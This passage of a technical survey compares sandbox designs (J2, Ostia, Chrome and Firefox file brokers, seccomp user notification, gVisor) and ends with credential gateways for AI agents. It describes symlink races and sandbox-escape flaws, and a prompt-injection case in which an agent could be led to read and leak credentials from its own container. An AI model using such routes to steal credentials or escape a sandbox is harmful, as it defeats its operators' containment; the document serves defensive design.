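Garfinkel and colleagues timed both sandboxes on a laptop with a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4 processor. Opening a file took 3.92 microseconds without a sandbox, 20.42 under J2 and 31.16 under Ostia. They divided the time as follows.

| Part of the cost, in microseconds | J2 | Ostia |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| Intercepting the call | 8.70 | 11.42 |
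| Making the policy decision | 3.27 | 9.26 |
| Other kernel work | 4.53 | 6.56 |
| Total | 20.42 | 31.16 |

The interception time is how much longer a trivial call, which only reports the user's identity, takes in a sandbox than the microsecond it takes without one. The policy decision time is the time saved by switching off the policy engine. The last category is the remaining time, which includes copying file names and, for Ostia, passing the descriptor.

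Both sandboxes have to switch from the client to another process and back for every call they check, so neither could get close to the speed of an unsandboxed call. More than half of the difference in speed between them comes from the policy decision. J2 mostly compares strings, whereas Ostia's policy engine often makes several system calls. Some of that extra time probably goes to protection that J2 doesn't have, since comparing strings doesn't prevent the race over symbolic links.

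Most programs spend little of their time opening files. At an additional 27 microseconds each, a program has to open about 37,000 files before Ostia costs it one second. Three ordinary workloads accordingly slowed by less than 1% under either sandbox:

- Apache served 5,000 web pages in 10.85 seconds without a sandbox, 10.88 under J2 and 10.90 under Ostia.
- Decompressing a 31-megabyte file took 3.13 seconds in all three cases.
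- Converting a 48-megabyte sound file took 14.91 seconds without a sandbox, 14.94 under J2 and 14.92 under Ostia.

Garfinkel and colleagues chose a software build as a bad case because it opens many files and starts many programs. Unpacking, configuring and compiling the compression program gzip took 8.12 seconds without a sandbox, 8.78 seconds under J2 (8.1% slower) and 10.11 seconds under Ostia (24.5% slower). They considered the slowdown tolerable because people rarely built untrusted software and could wait for the result.

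J2 was faster in these tests, but it slowed sharply when many processes made requests at once. In another test, a varying number of processes shared the work of opening and closing a million files. Without a sandbox, this took about 3.9 seconds regardless of the number of processes. The table gives the times under each sandbox.

| Number of processes | Seconds under J2 | Seconds under Ostia |
|---|---|---|
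| 1 | 20.89 | 31.07 |
| 10 | 22.79 | 31.62 |
| 25 | 29.12 | 32.71 |
| 50 | 55.48 | 32.77 |
| 100 | 375.96 | 31.87 |

J2 was still faster than Ostia with 25 processes. With 100, it took almost 12 times as long as Ostia, whose time had hardly changed. Garfinkel and colleagues attribute the difference to J2's single monitor, which has to answer requests from all the processes, while Ostia has a broker for each.

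A queue at the monitor can't be the whole explanation, because the laptop had one processor, so the work could not run in parallel under Ostia either, and the number of files was the same in every test. Some overhead in J2 must have grown with the number of waiting processes, perhaps from the monitor's repeated search for the next request, but the measurements do not isolate it.

Filtering does not require a single shared monitor. The original Janus had a separate monitor for each process, and J2's developers changed this because they expected a shared one to be faster under load. A version of J2 with separate monitors might have scaled as well as Ostia while keeping J2's lower overhead per call, but Garfinkel and colleagues did not test one.

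## Brokers in web browsers and in the Linux kernel's notification interface

Ostia needed its own kernel module to block the client's direct calls. Seccomp, the filter built into Linux, can now do this, so developers can include a delegating sandbox in an ordinary program. Chrome and Firefox contain one on Linux.

Chrome splits its work among several processes to limit the damage a hostile web page can do. Renderers, which handle the content of web pages, run with few privileges because attackers are likely to take them over, according to *Linux Sandboxing*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google bases Chrome. A renderer has an empty directory as its root and no direct access to the network. It also runs under a seccomp filter, which shields the kernel from hostile code.

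To write such a filter, developers need a complete list of the system calls the sandboxed code might make. Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* points out that the list must include calls in code they did not write, such as libraries that open files. With a broker, such a library can keep calling `open` as usual even though the filter refuses the call.

### From a refused call to an open file

In Chrome, the client process forks before its own filter takes effect, and the child process becomes the broker. As Chromium's *sandbox_linux.cc* shows, the broker then installs a seccomp filter on itself, based on the operations that its policy allows. That filter would still restrict an attacker who took over the broker.

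Suppose the policy lets a sandboxed process read `/home/ana/report.txt`.

1. The process calls `open`. Its seccomp filter matches the number of the call and traps it, so the kernel opens nothing.
2. The kernel sends the process a SIGSYS signal. A signal interrupts a program and makes it run a function called a handler, which Chrome has set up in advance.
3. The handler writes the type of operation, the path and the options into a message and sends it to the broker over a socket.
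4. The broker reads the message into its own memory and compares the request with its list of permitted operations and files.
5. If the policy forbids the request, the broker replies with an error. Otherwise it makes its own call to open the file and sends back the descriptor.
6. The handler returns the descriptor as the result of the original `open`, and the program continues.

The handler does the same job as Ostia's emulation library, and an attacker who controls the client can tamper with it in the same way. Chromium's *broker_client.cc* can optionally check the policy inside the client, which avoids sending the broker a request that it would deny. Security does not depend on this check, because the broker repeats it.

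Chrome uses both filtering and delegation. The filter blocks a sandboxed process from opening files directly, checking only the system call's number. The broker can read the file name, and it opens permitted files for the process.

### What Chrome's broker accepts

In Chromium 139, a version from 2025, the broker accepts nine operations, according to Chromium's *broker_host.cc*. A client can ask it to:

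- open a file, test whether it is accessible, or get its properties
- read where a symbolic link leads
- rename or delete a file
- create or remove a directory
- watch a directory for changes

Several system calls can lead to the same operation. For example, `open` and its newer variant `openat` both become a request to open a file. Chromium's *broker_process.cc* lists the calls that the broker can handle and rejects all others by default. Each policy can narrow the list.

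Because it handles so few operations, Chrome's broker avoids most of the client imitation that complicated Ostia's broker. It accepts only absolute paths, so it needs no record of the client's working directory, and none of its operations changes a user identity. It must still replace `self` in `/proc/self` with the client's process ID, because otherwise the client would get information about the broker.

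The broker also makes some decisions for the client. When it creates a file, it lets only the file's owner read or write it, whatever permissions the client requested. It refuses any file-opening option it doesn't recognise. If the policy lists one exact path, the broker opens the file using the policy's copy of the path rather than the client's.

Symbolic links are the weak point. Chromium's file-permission code compares paths as text. It rejects any path with a `..` component, then requires the path to equal a listed file or begin with a listed directory. The broker passes the approved path to an ordinary `openat` call, and the kernel follows any links along the way.

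A comment in the code warns that if the policy permits everything under `/good/`, an attacker who could turn `/good/folder` into a link to `../../` would gain access to the whole file system. Replacing a single listed file with a link would have a similar effect. The comment therefore says that "the system needs to ensure symlinks can not be created".

The broker offers no operation for creating links, but another program on the machine might create one. The check is therefore safe only if untrusted programs cannot change the listed paths. That is a reasonable assumption for system directories but not for a folder that several programs share. Chrome's broker prevents the race over arguments in shared memory, as Ostia's does, but whoever writes the policy must prevent the race over links.

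### The browser process as a much larger broker

The file broker handles only a small part of what Chrome does for web pages. Renderers request other resources from the main browser process, which has more privileges. That process is also a broker in the sense used here, but it accepts far more kinds of request than the file broker does, and each kind gives a compromised renderer additional privileged code to attack.

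Several flaws in this interface became public in 2025 and 2026, four of them in Mojo, Chrome's system for passing messages between processes. Tenable's *CVE-2025-4609* (2025) describes how Mojo on Windows could provide an incorrect handle, the Windows counterpart of a descriptor. Delegation depends on passing the right handle, because the client can use whatever it receives without a further check. Tenable's references include a news report about a researcher who earned $250,000 for a Chrome sandbox escape.

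An update to Chrome 148 in May 2026 fixed two flaws in which Mojo kept using memory after releasing it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8580* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of one at 9.6 out of 10. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-8523* covers the other, which an attacker could exploit after taking over a renderer. The fourth flaw, described in Averlon's *CVE-2026-14109*, was a failure to enforce policy in Mojo before Chrome 150.

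Other flaws were in features that a renderer can reach through the interface. Chrome 151 fixed three that could let an attacker in control of a renderer escape the sandbox:

- Averlon's *CVE-2026-17768* concerns a failure to validate untrusted input in WebSockets, which keep a connection open between a page and a server.
- Averlon's *CVE-2026-17856* concerns Chrome's network code on the Mac.
- Averlon's *CVE-2026-17710* concerns the handling of MHTML, a format that stores a web page in one file, also on the Mac.

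These records describe potential escapes and don't show that anyone attacked users this way. The severity ratings also differ widely. The policy failure in Mojo scored 9.6 on the general scale, but Chromium's developers rated it "Low". The flaws include missing validation and a wrong handle as well as memory errors, so rewriting the code to prevent memory errors would not remove them all.

Totals for the whole browser are much larger. Chrome 156 contained 353 security fixes, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026). *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* (Arntz, 2026) reports 204 fixes in Chrome 158, six of them for critical flaws. Neither total shows how many of the flaws were in the interface between processes. A later update to Chrome 158 fixed another critical sandbox escape, according to Windows Forum's *Chrome Critical Update Fixes CVE-2026-134401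 Sandbox Escape* (2026).

None of the seven records mentions the Linux file broker. The broker may still have bugs, but it has to handle only nine operations correctly, while the browser process has to handle nearly everything a web page can do.

### Firefox's broker

Firefox's file broker resembles Chrome's, and the two projects share code. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, compiles its seccomp policy with code from Chromium. Mozilla's *SandboxBroker.cpp* also takes its basic check of path names from there. The two brokers accept somewhat different operations:

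| Operation | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file, test access or get its properties | Yes | Yes |
| Read a link; rename or delete a file | Yes | Yes |
| Create or remove a directory | Yes | Yes |
| Watch a directory for changes | Yes | No |
| Change a file's permissions | No | Yes |
| Create a hard or symbolic link | No | Yes |
| Connect to a local socket | No | Yes |

Firefox's broker lets a client create links, which Chromium's comment describes as dangerous, but only if the policy lets the client write and create files at both the link's path and the target's path. A client therefore can't get the broker to create a link to Ana's private keys unless it already has those permissions for them.

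Firefox also does more to handle links that already exist. If the policy doesn't permit a path as the client wrote it, the broker checks whether the client reached it through a link in a directory that the client cannot write to. If so, the permissions of the original path apply. Otherwise the broker resolves every link and looks up the destination in the policy. Mozilla's developers added this last step mainly for Mesa, a graphics library, after its kernel interface moved. In each case the broker opens a path by name, so the race over links remains.

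Chrome's broker is a separate process with its own filter, while Firefox runs a broker thread for each child process in an unsandboxed process. An attacker who exploited a bug in Firefox's broker would therefore face fewer restrictions. But Firefox's broker shuts down when it receives a malformed message, on the assumption that the client is hostile, while Chrome's logs an error and waits for the next message.

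Both browsers redirect calls through a SIGSYS signal handler, which is an awkward place to do this work. The handler may run in several threads at once, as Mozilla warns in the code for Firefox's handler, or in the middle of another signal handler. It can also interrupt the program partway through another task, such as allocating memory, so it can use only functions that are safe to call at any moment.

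A Firefox developer who signs as jld recorded further limits in Mozilla's bug tracker. If a program has blocked the SIGSYS signal when the filter traps a call, the kernel kills the process. Even if the signal arrives, the thread may have too little stack memory for the handler to run, or its internal state may be inconsistent. The developer proposed using a newer kernel feature, seccomp user notification, to move the work out of the client, and called this the "least bad solution".

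### Seccomp user notification

With user notification, a seccomp filter can refer a client's system call to another process, the supervisor. According to the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the client gets a file descriptor for notifications when it installs the filter, and passes it to the supervisor. When the client makes a call that the filter refers, the kernel pauses the calling thread and sends the supervisor the call's number and arguments. If an argument points to a file name, the supervisor can read the name from the client's memory.

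The supervisor's response determines whether the arrangement is filtering or delegation:

| Supervisor's response | Who performs the operation | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error | Nobody | Linux 5.0 |
| Perform the operation and return its result | Supervisor | Linux 5.0 |
| Let the call continue | Client, through its original call | Linux 5.5 |
| Open a file and insert the descriptor into the client | Supervisor | Linux 5.9 |
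| Insert the descriptor and complete the call in one step | Supervisor | Linux 5.14 |

An example program in the manual uses both designs. When the client tries to create the directory `/tmp/x`, the supervisor creates it and reports success. When the client tries to create `./sub`, the supervisor lets the kernel carry out the client's own call.

If the supervisor lets a call continue, the check-to-use race returns, because another thread can change the file name in memory after the approval. User notification has no protected copy like J2's, so in this respect a continued call is less safe than one that J2 approved in 2003.

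The race over links also occurs here, and Naeem and Henry used it to test container software. They paused a program just before it mounted a file system, swapped a directory on the path for a link, and then let the call continue. The attack succeeded in all 100 runs. Without the pause, the attacker usually had at most 28 microseconds to make the swap, so the attack succeeded in only 603 of 2,000 runs. A real supervisor wouldn't wait for an attacker to finish the swap, but the longer it takes to decide, the more time the attacker has.

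The manual states that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions" about a system call. A supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or some other mechanism would still block it if its arguments became unsafe. In the manual's example, a container manager handles requests to mount file systems. The manager mounts a disk itself, since the container has no right to do so, but it lets the container mount a temporary file system, which the container may do without help. If the container changes the temporary file system request while it waits, the kernel still applies the container's limited rights.

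The warning covers the whole mechanism, but the race that the manual describes can happen only if the supervisor lets the original call continue. A supervisor avoids that race if it copies the name once and uses that copy to make the call itself, as Ostia's broker does. The Firefox proposal was for a security sandbox that works this way.

Such a sandbox must keep the notification descriptor away from the client, which could otherwise use it to answer its own notifications with "continue". The sandbox must also stop the client from installing another filter that takes precedence, because the supervisor might then receive no notification.

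The supervisor also has a harder job than a broker that receives messages, because it has to fetch arguments from a program that may change or exit:

- **Reused numbers.** The client may exit, and the kernel may give its thread number to an unrelated process. The supervisor could then read the wrong program's memory, so it has to confirm that the notification is still valid after it opens that memory.
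- **Interrupted calls.** A signal can cancel the client's call while the supervisor is working on it. The client may then reuse the memory that held the file name. The supervisor has to check the notification again after reading the name and before acting on it.
- **Results in memory.** Because a call can end at any time, the manual says that a supervisor can never safely write to the client's memory. This is a problem for calls such as `stat`, which return a file's properties there. Chrome avoids it by having the handler inside the client write the result.
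- **Stray descriptors.** If a signal cancels the call after the supervisor has inserted a descriptor, the client has an open file that it doesn't know about. The combined step in Linux 5.14 solves this problem.

Older systems were also a concern for Firefox, because in Linux 5.0 a supervisor could not insert descriptors directly, and the client would have needed a helper to receive them. Some Linux distributions and container systems might also block access to the client's memory. Mozilla gave the task a low priority, and about five years later it was still open.

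### Opening the right file with openat2

A broker can receive a file name safely and still open the wrong file. *Stable Channel Update for ChromeOS / ChromeOS Flex* (Menezes, November 2026) lists fixes for two such mistakes in Google's operating system. In one, a service for virtual machines compared the text of paths to decide whether one was inside another, which allowed a bypass of SafeFD, a library for opening files safely. In the other, a program with administrator rights followed a symbolic link, which let an ordinary user account destroy files or change their ownership anywhere on the system.

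The `openat2` call can close the gap that Chromium's developers described. A broker would open the permitted directory `/good` once and keep the descriptor. For each request, it would pass the kernel that descriptor and the rest of the path, such as `folder/file2`, with the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. If an attacker has turned `folder` into a link to `../../`, the path leads outside `/good`, so the call fails. Chromium 139's broker does not use `openat2`.

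The related option `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` makes the kernel treat the chosen directory as the root of the file system. A link to `/etc/hosts` would then lead to `/good/etc/hosts`. This suits a broker that serves a container, where absolute links should lead to the container's own files.

Some entries in `/proc`, called "magic links", look like symbolic links but can lead straight to an object outside the container. Both options currently block them, but this may change, so the Linux man-pages recommend that programs also set `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS`. If a broker sets an option that the kernel doesn't support, `openat2` returns an error, so the broker can't mistakenly rely on a protection that the kernel lacks. The older `openat` ignores unknown options.

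`openat2` only opens files and directories, so other operations need an extra step. To create a directory safely, a broker can open the parent with `openat2` and then call `mkdirat` with the parent's descriptor and the new name. Mounting is harder because the traditional `mount` call takes path names and has no options comparable to those of `openat2`, as Naeem and Henry explain. The container program crun opens the destination with `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` and mounts onto a `/proc` path that refers to the resulting descriptor. Newer Linux mount calls accept descriptors directly.

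## gVisor: a substitute kernel with a file broker

The browser brokers handle file operations, but a sandboxed process still makes its other permitted calls to the host's Linux kernel, where a bug could expose the whole machine. gVisor, a sandbox that Google open-sourced in 2018, puts a second kernel between the process and the host kernel.

gVisor runs containers, which are groups of processes with their own view of files and the network. Ordinary containers share the kernel of the host, the machine they run on. A program in one of them is therefore "only one system call away from host compromise", in the words of gVisor's introduction for security researchers.

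gVisor has two main parts. The Sentry is a kernel written in the programming language Go. It runs as an ordinary process and answers the container's system calls. The Gofer is a companion process with somewhat more privilege, which gives the Sentry access to files.

### How the Sentry answers a system call

When a program in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it before the host kernel handles it. By default, gVisor uses seccomp only to trap calls, not to decide which ones to allow. The Sentry then answers the call using its own records. For example, if the program requests its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its process table and returns it without involving the host.

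Some calls do need the host. A program reading from a pipe, a channel between two processes, may have to wait for data, so the Sentry may make a host call that puts a thread to sleep. This call differs from the program's own, and the Sentry supplies its arguments.

The Sentry mostly reimplements resources inside the sandbox, such as the process table or the network stack. A filter would instead let the program's own call continue, and Ostia's broker would perform the requested operation on the real resource. A trapped call in gVisor never continues into the host kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* contrasts this approach with sandboxes that trace a program and authorise its calls, which suffer from check-to-use races when the program has several threads.

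Jana and colleagues criticised delegating sandboxes because the Unix interface is hard to imitate. gVisor imitates far more of it than Ostia did. According to *G-Fuzz* (2024), a paper on a tool for finding bugs in gVisor, a version from January 2021 supported 260 system calls. But Ostia's broker used real privileges to imitate the interface, so a mistake about the client's identity could make it open the wrong file on the host. In gVisor, the Sentry keeps the records of identities and working directories but cannot open host files. If it wrongly treats a program as the container's administrator, that program may read other files in the container but gains no access outside it.

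### Why the sandbox must survive the loss of the Sentry

The Sentry handles every call from a possibly hostile program, so it is the part an attacker is most likely to take over. Ranjan and Voznika (2023) write in *Improved gVisor file system performance for GKE, Cloud Run, App Engine* that gVisor's threat model assumes this can happen. The original design therefore gave the Sentry no direct access to the file system.

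The host kernel confines the Sentry with a second layer of protection. The Sentry has an empty root directory and few privileges, and in the original design its seccomp filter blocks calls that open files, make network connections or start programs. The filter can be strict enough to break most applications because it only has to allow the calls the Sentry needs, whatever runs in the container. To reach the host, an attacker must first exploit a flaw in the Sentry and then another in whatever the second layer leaves exposed.

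Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured how much that is. The Sentry's filter allowed 84 system calls. They also checked 14 kernel features and other routes that past attacks had used:

| Sandbox | Routes reachable, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| gVisor | 5 |
| e2b, which uses small virtual machines | 7 |
| daytona, which uses ordinary containers | 11 |
| microsandbox, which uses small virtual machines | 11 |
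| arrakis, which uses small virtual machines | 12 |

A reachable route is not necessarily exploitable, and the study included no escape attempts. Its results still support the claim that a substitute kernel removes many of the usual attack routes. Some were closed because the Sentry doesn't implement the features they require.

One attack exploited a real Linux networking flaw through the loopback interface, which a machine uses to send network traffic to itself. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains that under gVisor this traffic stays in the Sentry's own network stack and never reaches the host. If the Sentry had contained the same flaw, the attacker would have taken over only the Sentry.

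The Gofer is the part of gVisor that uses delegation in Ostia's sense. Its client, the Sentry, cannot open files itself and relies on the Gofer to do so. The Gofer trusts the Sentry no more than Ostia's broker trusts the emulation library. But a program needs a bug to take over the Sentry, whereas it could overwrite the library directly.

### Opening report.txt through the Gofer

Suppose an administrator gives the document viewer's container access to the host's `/home` directory. The directory becomes a mount, which is a file tree attached at a chosen point in the container's own tree. When the container starts, the Gofer gives the Sentry an identifier for the top of the mount. The administrator's configuration sets the directory, and the Sentry cannot request a different one. In the original design, opening a file then takes these steps.

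1. The viewer calls `open` on `/home/ana/report.txt`, and gVisor passes the trapped call to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry sees that the path lies in the mount. It sends the Gofer a `Walk` request containing the mount's identifier and the remaining names, `ana` and `report.txt`.
3. The Gofer looks up each name in turn and returns an identifier for each. If it meets a symbolic link, it stops. The Sentry must then ask for the link's target and start a new walk.
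4. The Sentry sends an `OpenAt` request with the identifier for `report.txt`. The Gofer opens the file it has already found and can pass the Sentry a host descriptor, as Ostia's broker does.
5. The Sentry keeps that descriptor and gives the viewer a number of its own. When the viewer reads, the Sentry reads from the host file on its behalf.

The requests follow a protocol called LISAFS. gVisor's *LInux SAndbox FileSystem (LISAFS) Protocol* (2025) explains that if a broker looks up a path again for each operation, a malicious client may trick it into following a link that was not there before. The Gofer therefore looks up the path once, and the `Walk` request returns a "Control FD", an identifier that stays attached to the file it found. Opening the file produces a separate "Open FD", which allows reading or writing but not moving around the file tree. If an attacker replaces `report.txt`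 with a link between steps 3 and 4, the Gofer still opens the original file.

The Gofer never follows symbolic links, so when the viewer opens a link to `/etc/passwd`, it gets the container's version of that file. Chrome's broker lets the host kernel follow them.

An early flaw came from mismatched names. The Sentry kept a cached copy of the file tree, while the Gofer kept its own record of host paths. Cybersecurity Help's *Race condition in gVisor* (2018) describes how an attacker could make the two disagree and then overwrite files on the host. At that time, the Gofer used a modified version of an older protocol, 9P. gVisor's *Replacing 9P* (2021) acknowledges that the Gofer identified a file by its path for some operations and by a descriptor for others.

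Descriptors alone don't remove every race. A malicious program could move a directory while the Gofer is walking through it, so that the Gofer incorrectly determines whether the next file is inside the mount. LISAFS therefore requires the Gofer to block renames during a walk. This lock covers only requests that go through the Gofer, so another program on the host that uses the same directory can still move files and directories within it. *Replacing 9P* suggests `openat2` for some of these cases but says no general solution is clear, and calls the problem a fundamental limitation of filesystem sandboxing.

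For speed, LISAFS also lets the Sentry and the Gofer exchange messages through shared memory. The protocol includes a warning that the Sentry could change a message while the Gofer is reading it. Ostia avoided this race by sending messages over sockets.

### Directfs: handing over a whole file tree

A request to another process takes time even if the operation is trivial. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) found gVisor "severely hampered" by 9P and the separate Gofer. The older file system code sent at least three requests to look up the properties of `/foo/bar/baz`, one for each name. With LISAFS, the rewritten file system layer in the Sentry needed only one. Ranjan and Voznika reported that on App Engine, Google's service for running web applications, LISAFS made applications start more than 25% faster on average.

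In March 2023, the developers went further with a feature called directfs, which Ranjan (2023), in *Goferless Filesystem Available*, announced and which became the default that May. The Gofer still sets up the container's files, but it then hands the Sentry a descriptor for each mount. The Sentry uses these to find, open, create and delete files with its own calls to the host kernel. gVisor can thus divide the work in three ways:

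| What the Gofer hands over | What the Sentry can do by itself | What the Gofer still performs |
|---|---|---|
| No host descriptor | Nothing on the host file system | Every file operation, including reads and writes |
| A descriptor for one open file | Read or write that file, as its descriptor allows | Opening, creating, renaming and deleting files |
| A descriptor for a whole mount (directfs) | Operate on any file in the mount | Setting up the mounts and handing them over |

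gVisor's developers reported that the newer design made `stat`, the call that looks up a file's properties, more than twice as fast, but they warned against generalising from a test that only repeats one call. In more realistic tests, workloads took 12% less time, and the programming language Ruby loaded in 17% less. These are the developers' own figures, for files in directories attached from the host, where the older design had needed the Gofer most.

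Several restrictions remain under directfs:

- The Sentry's root directory is still empty, so an absolute path or a link to one leads nowhere useful.
- The Sentry cannot use `..` to climb out of a mount.
- Its seccomp filter requires the option that makes `openat` fail if the last part of the path is a link.
- The Sentry has no access to the host's `/proc` and receives no other host directories at startup.

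However, the Gofer no longer checks each operation. The filter used to block all calls that look up or open files, but now it has to allow them. This exposes more of the host kernel's file system code to a compromised Sentry. The Sentry also receives the Gofer's privileges, including the power to override ordinary file permissions. The developers acknowledged that gVisor now depends less on the system call filter and more on Linux's isolation of file trees.

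They nevertheless concluded that directfs did not compromise security. But *Filesystem*, a page in gVisor's documentation, says that turning directfs off "increases security" and reduces performance.

How much control the broker loses under directfs depends on the policy. If an administrator has given a container full use of a directory, a compromised Sentry could already request any file in it from the Gofer, so directfs exposes few additional files. The loss is greater if the broker is supposed to allow reading one report but not another, limit the number of files opened, or log each request, because it cannot do any of these after handing over the whole directory tree.

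The Gofer's usefulness also depends on the type of file system. It originally served Google's internal remote file systems, and only the Gofer held the credentials for them because a compromised Sentry must not obtain them. Remote files have no local directory to hand over unless someone first mounts them on the host. The developers argued that the Gofer had brought few advantages for local files, because it made the same kinds of system call that the Sentry could make itself. gVisor still supports custom Gofers for network storage and encrypted file systems.

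### Why Dangerzone turned directfs off

Dangerzone lets journalists and others open suspicious documents safely. It renders each page as an image inside a sandbox and builds a new document from the images. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) explains that the project added gVisor because the office software that renders the pages may contain flaws, and a container alone left the Linux kernel exposed.

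Dangerzone disabled directfs in September 2024. Perot gave two reasons in the project's commit messages (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024). Dangerzone is not sensitive to performance, and its developers wanted a guarantee that the conversion process could not open any files on the host. Directfs cannot provide that guarantee because it allows `openat`, though with severe restrictions. With directfs disabled, the rendering software can still open its own files inside the container, but the Gofer has to open them on the host.

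Dangerzone loses little by this choice because it needs few files. According to Dangerzone's *gVisor integration* (2025), the sandbox receives the document as an input stream and returns the images as an output stream. It doesn't need access to the user's folder containing the document.

In October, Pyrgiotis turned directfs back on because disabling it caused failures on Linux systems with a strict setting of Yama, a security module that limits how processes can inspect one another. Tails, a privacy-focused operating system that Dangerzone wanted to support, uses that setting. Métaireau disabled directfs again three weeks later.

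### Speed and compatibility

Independent measurements also show a slowdown, although they don't isolate the Gofer's share. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) timed a program that loaded a 50-megabyte file into memory. The program took 87 milliseconds in an ordinary container and 123 in a small Linux virtual machine. In gVisor it took about 1.3 times as long as in the virtual machine, or roughly 160 milliseconds.

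The delay gVisor adds may not matter if a program spends most of its time on something else. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that in a healthcare deployment of AI agents, gVisor made sequential file reads about 20% to 40% slower and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each response from their language model.

A substitute kernel also has to behave like the original. According to gVisor (2026), engineers at Tencent compared gVisor with ordinary containers more than 74,000 times, and found and fixed compatibility problems that accounted for about 1.7% of their test cases. Programs in the container cannot use a feature that the Sentry lacks, so gVisor's developers keep adding features. In September 2026 they announced support for systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems, which required several major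 additions to the Sentry. Each addition gives an attacker more code to probe in the first layer.

### Flaws inside and outside the sandbox

Go prevents many memory errors, but it cannot ensure that the Sentry manages the container's memory correctly. justi.cz's *gvisor lpe* (2018) demonstrates a flaw in the Sentry's handling of shared memory that let one program read and overwrite another program's memory. The attacker gained privileges inside the sandbox but did not escape from it.

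A flaw in the second layer was potentially more serious. The Sentry's seccomp filter permits only the system calls on a list. Until August 2018 that list included `renameat`, which let an attacker rename files on the host, according to *CVE-2018-16359 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Horn (2018), in *gVisor Sentry Invalid Access Vulnerability*, pointed out that the Sentry was not then confined to an empty root directory. An attacker would have needed control of the Sentry first, but the second layer exists to contain such an attacker, and allowing this one call was enough to breach it.

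The code that starts the sandbox also needs scrutiny. OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) records a flaw in `runsc`, gVisor's launch program, which initially ran with permissions similar to an administrator's. The flaw let unprivileged users of the machine access restricted files, and neither the Sentry nor the Gofer could have prevented it.

Published records understate the number of bugs in the Sentry. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the project does not normally assign a public vulnerability number to a problem that stays within one sandbox. One exception is the bug in INCIBE's *CVE-2023-7258* (2024), which let an administrator inside the container crash the sandbox. *G-Fuzz* found multiple vulnerabilities in a version of gVisor used in industry.

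Information can leak between sandboxes even when the Sentry and the Gofer work correctly. The host kernel keeps recently read file contents in memory, and two sandboxes that are allowed to open the same host file may share that copy. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points out that gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of these files. One sandbox may therefore be able to infer from the speed of a read whether another has recently used the file.

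## Agent gateways that run tool calls themselves

Ostia relied on the local kernel to refuse a program's direct calls, but many of an AI agent's tool calls act on other machines, such as a code-hosting site, a mail server or a cloud provider. These services generally accept any request that comes with a valid credential, such as a password, a key or a token (a string of characters that works like a password). A gateway can therefore stop an agent from acting on a remote service directly by holding the credential and not sharing it with the agent.

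Many agents hold such credentials directly. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages for agents) that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them. An attacker who obtains a token through one prompt injection can keep using it after the agent has stopped.

### Four designs for a gateway

Gateways differ in who holds the credential and who writes the request that reaches the service. Suppose an agent has to post a comment on a bug report at a code-hosting site.

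In the simplest design, the gateway only allows or denies the call. The program around the model sends the gateway a description of the comment, receives "allow" or "deny", and then posts the comment with its own credential if allowed. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that works this way by default. This is a weaker form of filtering than J2's, because the gateway can't stop a program that ignores a denial or skips the check.

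A proxy can instead hold the credential. The agent writes the rest of the request, and the proxy checks it, adds the credential and sends it. In aiAuthZ's optional component for this, the agent writes a placeholder with the name of a key, and the gateway substitutes the real key only after approving the call. This is delegation, because the agent can't perform the operation alone. But the agent still writes nearly the whole request, and the proxy has to interpret every part that matters to the policy.

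With an executor, the agent supplies only values, such as the bug report's number and the comment's text. The executor puts them into its own request, where the address and credential are fixed in advance.

Staged execution postpones operations until the agent has finished. While the agent runs, it can only add requested operations to a list. A separate job then checks the list and performs the permitted ones, using a credential that was never in the agent's environment.

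| Design | Who holds the credential | Who writes the final request | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Proxy that adds a credential | Proxy | Agent, except for the credential | Proxy |
| Executor | Executor | Executor, using the agent's values | Executor |
| Staged execution | Later job | Later job, using the agent's recorded values | Later job |

Only the check-only design is plain filtering. Deployed systems often combine several designs.

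### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is a hosted service that runs Anthropic's model Claude on long tasks. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the first version put the credentials in the same container as the code Claude wrote and the harness, the program that calls the model and routes its tool calls. To steal the credentials, an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use them to start new sessions without restrictions.

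Anthropic's engineers moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials where code in the container can't reach them. They could have given these tokens narrower rights instead, but they were reluctant to rely on that. It assumes that Claude can't do much with a limited token, and such assumptions go out of date as models improve.

Suppose Claude needs to update a ticket in a company's support system.

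1. Before the call, a vault outside the sandbox already holds the access token for the support system.
2. Claude makes a tool call, which goes to a dedicated MCP proxy together with a token that identifies the session.
3. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credential in the vault.
4. The proxy calls the support system with that credential and returns the result.

The harness never handles the credential, so even an attacker who controls everything Claude reads and writes can't make the harness reveal it. Someone who stole the session token could perhaps use it to request calls through the proxy, but the support system would not accept that token.

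The proxy is a broker, but Anthropic's account explains only where the credentials are kept and describes no rules for the arguments of a call. Because a gateway holds the credentials, it can enforce such rules, but someone has to write them. Without them, a hijacked agent can misuse any tool connected to its session.

Anthropic handles Git, the version-control system, differently. When the sandbox starts, the service uses a repository's access token to copy the repository into it. It also connects the token to the copy's "remote", Git's record of the server the copy came from. Programs in the sandbox can then send and fetch changes without the agent handling the token.

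This arrangement is safe only if the token stays outside the sandbox. Git normally stores a token included in the remote's address in a plain configuration file, which any program in the sandbox could read. Anthropic states that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, which implies a different setup, but does not describe it.

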